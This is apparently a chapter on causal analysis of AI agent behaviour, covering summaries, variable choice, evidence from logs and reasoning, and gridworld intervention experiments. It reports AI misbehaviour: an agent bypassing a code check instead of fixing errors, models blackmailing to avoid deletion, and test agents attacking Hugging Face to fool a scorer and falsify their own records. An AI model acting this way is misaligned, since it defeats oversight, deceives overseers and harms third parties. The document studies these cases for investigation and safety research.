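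The groups come without names. "Pictures that send the agent left" correctly describes one group but is useless for prediction, because the analyst has to run the agent to find out whether a new picture belongs. A causal summary needs a feature that divides the pictures in the same way but that people can recognise without running the agent, such as "the green apple is on the left". Choosing this feature goes beyond the data, since several features may divide the tested pictures identically and so support rival explanations.

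### Grouping histories by what follows them

An agent with memory can respond to the same picture with different actions depending on what came before, so the variable has to summarise a history. In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed grouping histories into causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next.

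That definition suits a process that runs by itself. An agent also receives inputs, and in 2015 Nix Barnett and Crutchfield extended the idea to systems that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. Here a history h contains both the past inputs and the past outputs, and the comparison covers every possible sequence x of future inputs:

```
h ~ h'   if, for every x,
P(future outputs | h, future inputs = x) = P(future outputs | h', future inputs = x)
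```

An epsilon-transducer consists of these states, together with the probabilities of each output and each move to a new state, given the current state and the next input.

Suppose an agent sees a key, a door or an empty room in each round. It opens a door if it has seen a key in any earlier round, and otherwise walks past. After ten rounds there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible sequences of inputs, but only two causal states, "has seen a key" and "has not". Seeing a key puts the agent in the first state, where it stays. Someone who knows the current state can predict the agent's responses to any future sequence as well as someone who remembers all ten rounds.

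Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001 that causal states are the smallest grouping of histories that loses no predictive power. If another grouping predicts equally well, all the histories in any one of its groups must have the same future, because otherwise grouping them would lose predictive power. Each group therefore fits inside a single causal state, so there must be at least as many groups as causal states. In the key example, adding a third group for "saw a key more than five rounds ago" would not improve prediction, while merging the two states would make the agent's response to a door unpredictable.

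"Causal" is a slightly misleading name. If a bell rang whenever a key appeared, the same two states would predict the agent's behaviour equally well whether the agent responded to the key or the bell.

Even the smallest lossless grouping can have an enormous number of states. A user can ask a language model to repeat the first word of a conversation, so two conversations with different first words generally belong to different states. The same is true of almost any other detail the model can still retrieve. For such agents, the analyst has to decide in advance which behaviour to predict, such as whether the agent will delete a file, and group the histories that make this behaviour about equally likely.

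### How a second variable repairs a summary

An invented agent with a choice of one green and one red apple can show how much depends on the range of situations. It picks the green apple 95% of the time, but only 55% of the time when the red one is nearer. The analyst's first summary is "it picks green". Let q be the share of cases in which the red apple is nearer. The summary is then right with probability

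```
0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.55 × q = 0.95 − 0.40q
```

If q is 10%, the summary is right 91% of the time. If q is 60%, it is right only 71% of the time, although the agent hasn't changed. An analyst who needs 90% accuracy can use the summary as long as the red apple is nearer in no more than 12.5% of cases.

Suppose the analyst measured the 91% in the first mix and uses it as the forecast for every mix. The table compares that forecast with one from a model that adds a second cause, whether the red apple is nearer.

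| Share of cases with red nearer | How often the agent picks green | Forecast without distance | Forecast with distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 60% | 71% | 91% | 71% |
| 100% | 55% | 91% | 55% |

Adding distance corrects the forecast of the rate, and the forecast stays correct when the mix changes. Adding distance does not yet improve guesses about single choices. Green is still more likely to be chosen when red is nearer, so the best guess under either model is always green, which is right 71% of the time in the second mix.

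Whether the one-cause model passes depends on which measure of error from the previous pages is used. Its forecast of 91% is 4 percentage points too low when green is at least as near and 36 points too high when red is nearer, which is its largest error. Its average error is 7.2 points in the first mix and 23.2 in the second. With a tolerance of 10 points, it passes on average in the first mix and fails every other test. No other single forecast would bring the largest error within tolerance, because even the best compromise, 75%, is 20 points out in both kinds of case.

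In the model with distance, "red is nearer" may itself combine cases with different effects. Suppose the agent picks green 80% of the time when the red apple is one step nearer and 30% of the time when it is five steps nearer, and the 55% is the average of these two equally common cases. "Red is nearer" would then have the same fault as "total cholesterol", since its effect would depend on how someone brings it about. Splitting it into "one step nearer" and "five steps nearer" removes the fault and improves the guesses about single choices, because red is now the better guess at five steps. In the second mix, these guesses would be right 83% of the time instead of 71%.

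An analyst could keep dividing the cases like this until every picture had its own value. The analyst can stop once no experiment within the stated range moves the rate by more than the tolerance, because further variables would make the summary longer without making it more useful.

### Trading simplicity, accuracy and range

When a summary isn't accurate enough, the analyst can add a variable or narrow the claim. The narrower claim "It picks green when green is at least as near" is right 95% of the time, but it applies to only 40% of cases in the second mix. The analyst can also keep the summary as it is and report a larger error. Rubenstein and colleagues remark that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complex one.

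Researchers who study the inside of neural networks face a similar trade-off. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They then tested accounts of how it did so, such as "it adds the first two numbers and then the third", by copying part of the network's internal activity from one sum into another and checking whether the answer changed as the account predicted. In many of the middle layers, every non-trivial account was only partly accurate. They therefore used different accounts for different sums and left some sums unexplained. The more sums they tried to explain, the less accurately the combined account matched the network.

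They also point out that an account with no internal structure is always accurate, because it has no content. The black-box equivalent is "the agent picks one of the apples", which is always right but doesn't identify which apple. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a summary.

### Practical rules for choosing variables

The analyst should be able to set each variable without automatically setting another. Déletang and colleagues advise making variables logically independent if the analyst wants to make arbitrary interventions. In a corridor with a green apple at one end and a red apple at the other, "green is on the left" and "red is on the right" are the same fact, so no experiment can change one without the other. In a subtler case from physics, Beckers and colleagues point out that it is unclear what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while keeping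 its pressure and volume constant.

Variables that merely occur together are acceptable because the analyst can vary them separately. In the grass-and-sand experiments, the floor and the position of the reward always matched until the researchers changed one alone. With language models, an edit may change more than the analyst intended. Karvonen and colleagues used another language model to remove such edits from their evaluation data.

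A cause should also be neither too specific nor too broad for its effect. Philosophers call this proportionality, an idea that Geiger and colleagues credit to Stephen Yablo and James Woodward. In Yablo's example, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. The proportional cause is that the target was red. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is too specific, because it wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target. "It pecked because the target was coloured" is too broad, because the bird would not have pecked at a blue one.

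If changing from one value to another makes no difference to the behaviour, the variable is too specific and the analyst should merge those values. If different versions of the same value produce different behaviour, the variable is too broad and the analyst should split that value.

For example, a language model's randomNum error almost vanished when the parameters max and min were renamed a and b. An explanation that mentions only "max" and "min" would be too specific, because Karvonen and colleagues found that "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error. Citing parameter names in general would be too broad, because "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed the error just as a and b did. Their explanation, that names suggesting a range trigger the error, groups the names by their effect.

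Some behaviour may have no short causal explanation. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose protagonist changes from Sarah to Anna after minor edits to the prompt. They excluded such unstable effects from their evaluation because they did not expect anyone to predict them from properties that people can currently describe. In such a case, an analyst should report that no short explanation works, instead of adding variables until the model reproduces the experiments already done.

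Finally, the analyst should state the range of use in the summary. "The agent prefers green apples" leaves out the distances, the mix of cases and the size of the error. A usable version for the invented agent would be: "In corridors with one green and one red apple, both within ten steps, the agent picks green in about 95% of runs if green is at least as near. If red is nearer, by one step in half the runs and by five steps in the other half, the agent picks green in about 55%." A reader can tell which new situations this version covers, and an analyst who finds a different rate within that range knows that the summary is wrong.

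## Finding candidate causes in an agent's records

An experiment can only test a cause that somebody has thought of. The apple corridor is an invented example with two obvious candidates, the colour and the lamp, and little else in it. A real language-model agent may work for days and leave a record of millions of words, many of which could have affected what it did next. Analysts can draw hypotheses from the log of the agent's actions, comparisons between runs, the agent's written reasoning, and the guesses of other language models.

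### Action logs and comparisons between runs

An action log lists in order what the agent observed and did. The order alone rules out some candidate causes. If an agent deletes a file and only later reads a message asking it to tidy the folder, the message did not cause the deletion.

The analyst can narrow the list further by comparing runs with and without the behaviour, if both are available. Suppose an agent deleted a file in 100 runs, and an error message preceded the deletion in 90 of them. The message is a weak lead if it also appeared in 90 of 100 runs without a deletion, but worth testing if it appeared in only 20. It might still not be the cause, since a difficult task could produce both the message and the deletion.

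Comparing runs that all start from the same prompt cannot identify a cause in that prompt, because the runs all share it. They differ only by chance, in the words the model chose or the results its tools returned. If every run shows the behaviour, there are also no runs without it to compare against. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, mainly because that show came first in the list. The investigator discovered this only by moving the show to the end, after which the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

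### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. In the *Phineas and Ferb* case, the chain of thought gave the show's fame as the explanation. A reader would have found this plausible and had no reason to consider the order of the list.

Many investigations nevertheless start with the agent's written reasoning. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating harmful actions by AI models, calls this work "model forensics" and treats reading the chain of thought as its first step. The essay argues that even a perfect monitor that answered every yes-or-no question about an agent would not be enough, because the analyst would still have to know which questions to ask.

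Finding the cause may require asking a question that would not occur to someone thinking about human motives. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had invented web search results when the real results contained fake defamatory claims about the company. Closer examination of what looked like deception showed that the model had taken the claims for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model), which it had learned in training to ignore.

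The same essay shows how a remark in the reasoning can become a tested hypothesis. Researchers asked the language model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to a code library and save its changes. The library already contained many errors that the check detects, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of runs the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

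If the model was avoiding effort, it should use the workaround less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task and thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes say that they should be left alone when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers also gave the model a chance to hide what it had done by choosing a narrow scope for a review, and it did not choose the narrow scope more often after cheating. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, which they define as knowingly acting against the user's intent. They add that the model might have recognised the test or found it confusing.

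In other cases, the motive a model writes down has little influence on what it does. The essay cites two studies of models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

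The reasoning can also omit the cause. In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning did not mention how it would portray him. When the investigator replaced Wilson's name with a fictional one, the peace-seeking description appeared in 3 of 30 responses. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge of the real Wilson overrode the request.

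Such omissions are hard to count because someone has to know the real cause to notice that it is missing. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose work Karvonen and colleagues cite, looked for contradictions instead. A model may answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and again when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving an argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot fully explain the model's answer, although the contradiction doesn't show what is missing. Arcuschin and colleagues found such cases in leading models without planting any clue in the prompts.

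To measure how often a model names the cause of its behaviour, researchers usually plant the cause themselves. Karvonen and colleagues used two types of cue: the user's own opinion on a moral dispute, and a hint on an exam question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B. For each type, they took 150 cases in which the cue had changed the model's answer and asked the model why it gave that answer. The table shows how often it named the cue.

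| Model | User's opinion | Exam hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 38% |

The models therefore left out a known cause in 62% to 100% of these cases. They gave these explanations afterwards, without having written out their reasoning first, so the figures don't measure how often chains of thought omit a cause. The figures also cover only two models from one family and cues that researchers chose.

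An outside reader can make the opposite mistake. When Claude Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts about moral disputes, it named the user's opinion as the cause every time, even in the 150 comparison cases, where the opinion merely agreed with the answer the model in the transcript gave without it. A reader who always blames the most conspicuous feature, like one who never does, cannot tell when that feature was the cause.

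Written reasoning seems to contain some useful information. Karvonen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 read transcripts and judge which changes to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Given a change that mattered and one that did not, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time for models that answered directly, and 87% for a model that showed its reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the visible reasoning helped, though the two figures come from different sets of cases.

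### Asking a language model to guess the cause

An analyst can also describe the behaviour to a language model and ask what might explain it. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four behaviours from a 2026 paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who had built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The paper presented a cause for each behaviour that its authors had found with the tool:

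- **Language switching.** A model replied in Russian to an English prompt. Its fine-tuning data had paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.
- **Misreported tool result.** A model gave the correct answer to a sum and silently ignored a calculator that had returned a wrong one. It had worked out the answer itself while reading the problem.
- **Planning in poetry.** A model completed a rhyming couplet. It had already represented a candidate rhyme at the end of the first line and wrote towards it.
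- **Answer thrashing.** A model kept stating a wrong answer although its reasoning reached the right one. It had memorised the problem with an incorrect answer during training.

Karvonen and colleagues wrote a description of each behaviour that left out the cause. They gave each description to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data predate the paper, and asked each model ten times for its five best hypotheses. Opus 4.8 then judged which hypothesis, if any, was the first to match the published cause.

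| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

Both models named the published cause within three guesses in at least 6 of 10 samples for every behaviour. Over all 80 samples, they named it within three guesses in 74 and on the first guess in 57. Karvonen and colleagues expect that for most unexpected behaviours, a leading model could produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make working out which guess is right the harder task.

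The test is small, covering only four behaviours from a single paper. Ten samples from one model on one behaviour show only how consistently that model guesses. People who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, and may have unintentionally made the causes easier to guess. The judge compared guesses with the published cause but did not check that the cause was correct. The published causes also concern training data or internal computation, whereas a black-box analyst needs to know which features of the input matter. The test supports Karvonen and colleagues' estimate of 10 to 100 guesses, but the estimate is an opinion and the test did not measure that number.

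Their own investigations give more direct evidence that plausible guesses are often wrong. For the randomNum error, the investigator also considered whether the surrounding code had caused the model's mistake. The error rate was 93% when the function appeared on its own and 87% in the full script, so the surrounding code was not the cause.

A long list of guesses also takes many responses to test. Testing 100 guesses with 30 responses each takes 3,000 responses. If one guess is right and each of the others has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, about five wrong ones will pass too, unless the analyst requires a large effect or repeats the successful tests. This is manageable when a response takes seconds, but when an agent runs for days, the analyst can do only a few experiments, so it still matters a great deal which hypotheses are tested first.

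### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must obtain a secret string, called a flag, by using a specific weakness in a program. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

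OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from the removals the report notes, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

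The researchers first had to find out how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. By their second visit they were working with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, including some from the earlier set. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found it for 93, and for six more they found the agent that was probably responsible. They estimate that the final set covers slightly over 90% of activity on the board.

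Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI initially described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions.

As part of the evidence, an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and listed every motive each one expressed. It found an interest in the scorer in 97, and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. Since most agents expressed both, these counts barely help to decide between the two explanations. The analyst then chose a main motive for each agent, picking the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

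The agents' earlier actions support the same conclusion. They had worked out how to obtain their flags without using the intended weakness, so they had little need to steal them. Many were also convinced that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which was true of an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs in the benchmark. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without the intended weakness. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but the agents were trying to get past one, which explains why they kept searching after they had the answers.

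Fast Company Middle East's *We finally know more about OpenAI's rogue-agent incident* calls this an entirely different reason from the one first assumed. That overstates the difference, because many agents also sought solutions or transcripts.

### AI analysts and altered records

Nobody could have read all these transcripts in six days, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worry that its summaries made the agents' reasoning look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. It also made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and was often hard to check.

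About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but they could not rule this out. An AI analyst's report that repeats an agent's stated motive is not independent evidence for that motive, especially if the analyst and the agent are the same model.

Some of the records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had altered the recorded results of their own actions, apparently to test on a small scale a way to deceive the scorer. A search for agents that manipulated their chain of thought for the same purpose found none. This makes the written reasoning more credible evidence of what the agents were trying to do, but it doesn't show that the reasoning included every cause of their behaviour.

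### What the records left open

One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. These are two candidate causes, and we cannot separate them using the records alone. An agent might have joined because its task was impossible, because others had already joined, or only because both were true. The false belief about the scorer is another candidate. Training is also a candidate, since an OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

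Comparisons between runs do not help much here. OpenAI selected the main set of transcripts because the agents had used the board, so the set doesn't show how similar agents behaved without it. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% joined the attack, leaving few others to compare them with. Activity later fell sharply, after the agents had failed to find anything useful about the scorer. Many of them, including the main coordinators, also stopped running at about the same time, probably because of some outside process. Wijk and colleagues think both contributed to the decline, but the records don't show how much each mattered.

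Separating the candidate causes would require running similar agents under different conditions in a closed environment. For example, some could receive solvable tasks, others could learn how the scoring really works, and others could find an empty board. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents because they could not query it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype not intended for release, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not query it either. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour.

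METR had asked for much broader access shortly after the attack became public. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations into the root causes of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The table compares its proposal with the access Wijk and colleagues had.

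| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see their influence | Outside the agreed scope |
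| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Investigators would need more than access to the model to repeat the events exactly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that they also need the full message history and a copy of the agent's files, and may have to simulate any outside services the agent used. In this case, they would also need the message board as it stood when each agent first read it.

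## Six experiments on agents in a simulator

An agent in a small simulated world is far easier to rerun than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the agent and its surroundings run in one program, which an analyst can copy. Déletang and colleagues introduced their method in such worlds. They used it to investigate six questions about trained agents, and they argue that observation alone could not have answered any of them.

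The worlds are grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. Some squares hold a wall, a door, a key or a "pill", which rewards the agent for reaching it. In four of the six experiments, two agents appear to do a task equally well, and the analyst has to find out how they differ.

### Rewinding and branching

A fixed random seed makes every run repeatable, so an analyst can go back to any step and start a new branch from it.

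Google DeepMind's *agent_debugger*, the code that accompanies the experiments, saves the whole situation at each step in a record called a node. A node holds the state of the world, the agent's memory and seed, its last action and what it is about to see. It can also hold a list of moves that the analyst wants to force on the agent. The network's weights are not in the node, so the experiments leave the trained network as it is. A typical experiment has five steps:

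1. Run the agent from a starting node to a chosen step.
2. Copy the node at that step and change one thing in the copy, such as the position of a pill, the type of floor or the agent's next two moves.
3. Let the agent continue from the changed copy.
4. Record a few high-level variables, such as the side on which the agent ends up.
5. Repeat from many other starting nodes.

The original node remains, so the analyst can start several branches from the same moment. The published notebook prepares 100 starting nodes and reuses them for each setting of a variable, so the settings differ only in what the analyst changed.

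Each rollout gives one outcome, and the analyst wants a probability. Déletang and colleagues typically counted outcomes over 1,000 rollouts and combined the counts with a flat Dirichlet prior. This is a starting assumption that every possible set of probabilities is equally plausible. In practice it adds one imaginary rollout to each possible outcome:

```
estimated P(outcome x) = (n_x + 1) / (n + k)
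```

Here n is the number of rollouts, n_x is the number that ended in x, and k is the number of possible outcomes. If an agent succeeds in 10 rollouts out of 10, the estimate is 11/12, or 0.917. For 1,000 out of 1,000, it is 0.999. With no rollouts, it is 1/2, so an untested setting gets the same estimate as one in which the agent succeeds half the time.

The formula may also explain why 0.996 appears so often in the results. A perfect record in 250 rollouts gives 251/252, which rounds to 0.996, so an agent with that score may never have failed.

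The counts supply the probabilities in a causal model, but the analyst has to draw the model's arrows.

### Does the pill or the floor guide the agent?

The first experiment takes place in a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot of the T and has to turn left or right to reach a pill. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A trained in mazes where the type of floor always showed which side the pill was on, while agent B trained in mazes where the two varied independently.

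When Déletang and colleagues only observed the agents, agent A ended up on the left in 99.6% of the runs with the pill on the left. When they placed the pill on the left themselves and let the floor vary, the figure fell to 53.6%, close to chance. When they changed the floor instead, agent A went to the side the floor indicated. Agent B went to the pill in both cases.

The 2021 report is inconsistent about which floor goes with which side. Its text pairs sand with left, but its results table pairs grass with left. The released code agrees with the table, so this section pairs grass with left and sand with right, though the conclusion is the same either way.

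In the causal model, R is the side with the pill, F is the floor and T is the side where the agent ends up. A hidden confounder, the type of world, sets both R and F. The adjustment formula removes the confounding by looking at each type of floor separately and then averaging:

```
P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | R = left, F = f) × P(F = f)
```

Watching gives an average that weights each floor by how often it occurs when a pill is on the left, whereas the formula uses how common each floor is overall. In agent A's world, the floor is always grass when a pill is on the left.

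The formula also lets us work out how agent A behaves when the floor and the pill disagree. On grass, it reaches a pill on the left with probability 0.996. Let x be the probability on sand, and suppose that the two floors are equally common:

```
0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × x = 0.536,   so x = 0.076
```

Agent A would then reach a left-hand pill on sand in about 8% of runs. This figure is sensitive to the mix of floors, and would be only about 2% if 53% of the rollouts happened to be on grass.

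An analyst can use the adjustment formula without an experiment only if the hidden variable affects the agent solely through the floor and the pill, and the record includes runs with every combination of the two. If the floor matched the pill in 90% of runs, the other 10% would provide the missing combinations. But the match is perfect in agent A's world, so a pill never appears on the left of a sandy maze unless the analyst builds a maze that way.

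### Where an agent keeps its memory

The second experiment tests how an agent remembers something it can no longer see. The agent again has to choose between left and right, but now it sees only the squares next to it. A patch of grass or sand at the start shows which way to go, but the agent can no longer see this cue when it has to turn. Agent A's network has a component that carries information from one step to the next, while agent B's network does not.

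Agent B nevertheless did almost as well as agent A. The passage from the cue to the junction is wide, and both agents usually moved straight to the side on which they would later turn. An agent that walks along the left-hand wall does not need to remember the cue, because it can tell from its position which way to turn.

To test this, Déletang and colleagues pushed the agents to the opposite wall. In the released code, the push is two forced moves early in the run, after which the agent chooses its own moves again. The table gives the probability that each agent finished at the correct end.

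| Cue and intervention | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The push made no difference to agent A. Agent B nearly always went to the end nearest where it landed, so its memory of the cue was its position in the passage. Anything else that moved agent B sideways, such as a collision with another agent, would presumably have had the same effect.

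Someone who knew that agent B's network had no memory component could have predicted that it would store the cue outside the network, but would still have had to guess where. The analyst also has to notice that position might matter, since the task description includes only the cue and the two ends.

### Testing each part of a room

The third experiment tests whether an agent can solve every version of a task. The agent has to reach a pill in a square room. Agent A trained with the pill anywhere in the room, and agent B with the pill only in the southern quadrant. If the analyst tests both agents in the rooms agent B trained in, they look equally good, with success rates of 98.8% and 96.5%.

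Déletang and colleagues divided the room into four quadrants, moved the pill into each one by intervention, and estimated a success rate for each quadrant from 1,000 rollouts per agent. They used quadrants because testing every possible position would be slow in a larger world, and a single average would not show where an agent fails.

| Where the analyst puts the pill | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
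| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

If the pill were equally likely to be in each quadrant, agent B would find it about 61% of the time, but that average would not show that the agent does much worse when the pill is in the north than in the west. Déletang and colleagues note that agent B's performance falls as the pill moves away from the south, which suggests that what it learned partly carries over to nearby positions. Distance does not explain the whole pattern, because the east and the west are both next to the south, yet their success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

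The released code's version of the restricted room also starts the agent near the corner opposite the pill. If agent B was trained and tested in that version, a pill in the north would have been near its starting position, and agent B would have walked away from it in most runs. "Agent B gets worse with distance from the south" and "agent B heads south" are both plausible summaries of the table, and varying the starting position as well as the pill's position would help to choose between them.

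Déletang and colleagues call an agent robust if it completes every task in the class the analyst cares about. Four success rates can't establish robustness, since each covers many positions. An analyst could divide the worst quadrants further.

### A counterfactual without a rerun

The first three experiments are about how an agent behaves on average, but the fourth is about what one particular agent would have done in one particular run. Two identical rooms each contain a red pill and a green pill, and at the start a gate to one of the rooms opens at random. An unknown agent goes through the left gate and takes the red pill. The question is whether it would have taken the red pill if the right gate had opened instead.

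Someone with the simulator could rewind the run and open the other gate. Déletang and colleagues consider what to do when this is impossible because the agent acts in the real world or its owner restricts access. Wijk and colleagues were in a similar position when they could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

The solution is to learn from other agents. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to prefer red pills and another to prefer green ones, and used rollouts of both to estimate how each type behaves. They assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be either type. The answer then takes three steps:

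1. Use the observed run to work out what type of agent it was. An agent that takes a red pill is a red-lover with probability 0.996.
2. Set the gate to "right" in the model and keep that conclusion about the agent's type.
3. Predict the choice by averaging over the two types.

The calculation can be done by hand. Because the two types mirror each other, a red-lover takes the red pill with a probability of about 0.996 and a green-lover with a probability of about 0.004, whichever gate is open:

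```
P(red, had the right gate opened | left gate, red)
   = 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004
   = 0.992
```

This agrees with the value of 0.992 that Déletang and colleagues report. For a new agent, the probability of taking red when the analyst opens the right gate is only 0.5, because the agent might be of either type. The counterfactual probability is much higher because the first run showed which type this agent probably is.

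The result depends on the reference population. Suppose there were a third type, which takes red in the left room and green in the right, and all three types were equally common. The observed run would almost rule out the green-lover but would fit the other two types equally well. The probability that the agent would have taken red in the right room would then fall from 0.992 to about 0.5, even though the evidence about the agent had not changed.

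Nobody can check such an answer by experiment if the run cannot be repeated. Déletang and colleagues accept this and conclude that an analyst cannot make meaningful counterfactual claims without a suitable reference population. For a language model, earlier versions might serve as the population, but the analyst would have to argue that the new version behaves like them in the relevant respect.

### Which agent is the leader?

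In the fifth experiment, the task is to find the direction of the causal arrows, which the analyst already knows in the first four. A blue agent and a red agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One is the leader and chooses at random. The other imitates it, apart from occasional random moves.

We cannot tell which agent leads just by watching them. Suppose that the two agents move in the same direction 90% of the time. If blue leads, the probability that both go left is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and it is the same if red leads. The probabilities of every other combination of moves are also the same under both explanations, so even a million observed rounds would not change the odds between them.

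The analyst therefore pushes the red agent to the left and looks at what blue does. If red is the leader, blue should follow it with probability 0.9. If blue is the leader, the push has no effect on blue, which still goes left with probability 0.5. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that blue leads:

```
Blue goes left:    0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357
Blue goes right:   0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833
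```

Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823, using match rates that they estimated from 1,000 rollouts. (They describe the imitator as taking a random action 10% of the time. If half of these random actions matched the leader by luck, the match rate would be 95% and the second probability would be 0.909, so 90% fits their results better.)

A single push is weak evidence, particularly when blue goes left, which both explanations allow. Repeated pushes quickly distinguish the two explanations. The odds that red leads are multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each time blue follows red, and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 each time it does not. The table assumes that the rounds are independent.

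| Pushes of the red agent | Times blue follows | Probability that red leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.643 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.975 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.006 |

The fourth row shows a typical result of 20 pushes if red leads, and the last row shows a typical result of 10 pushes if blue leads. A leader that the analyst hasn't pushed goes a different way from the pushed agent half the time, and each mismatch is strong evidence against red being the leader.

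The calculation compares only the explanations the analyst has listed. If both agents copied a signal the analyst had not noticed, blue would follow a pushed red agent only about half the time, and the formula would assign a high probability to blue being the leader. Pushing blue as well would reveal the mistake, because red would not follow blue either.

### Tracing a decision through its causes

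The last experiment examines the path by which one variable influences another. An agent starts in a small room with a key, and a pill lies behind a door. The door is open in about half the runs. When it is closed, the agent needs the key to get through. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, and agent B only with closed ones. Agent A gets the pill in 97.7% of runs and agent B in 99.1%.

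Let D be the state of the door, K whether the agent picks up the key, and R whether it gets the pill. The question is whether D affects R through K (D → K → R), that is, whether the agent fetches the key because the door is closed.

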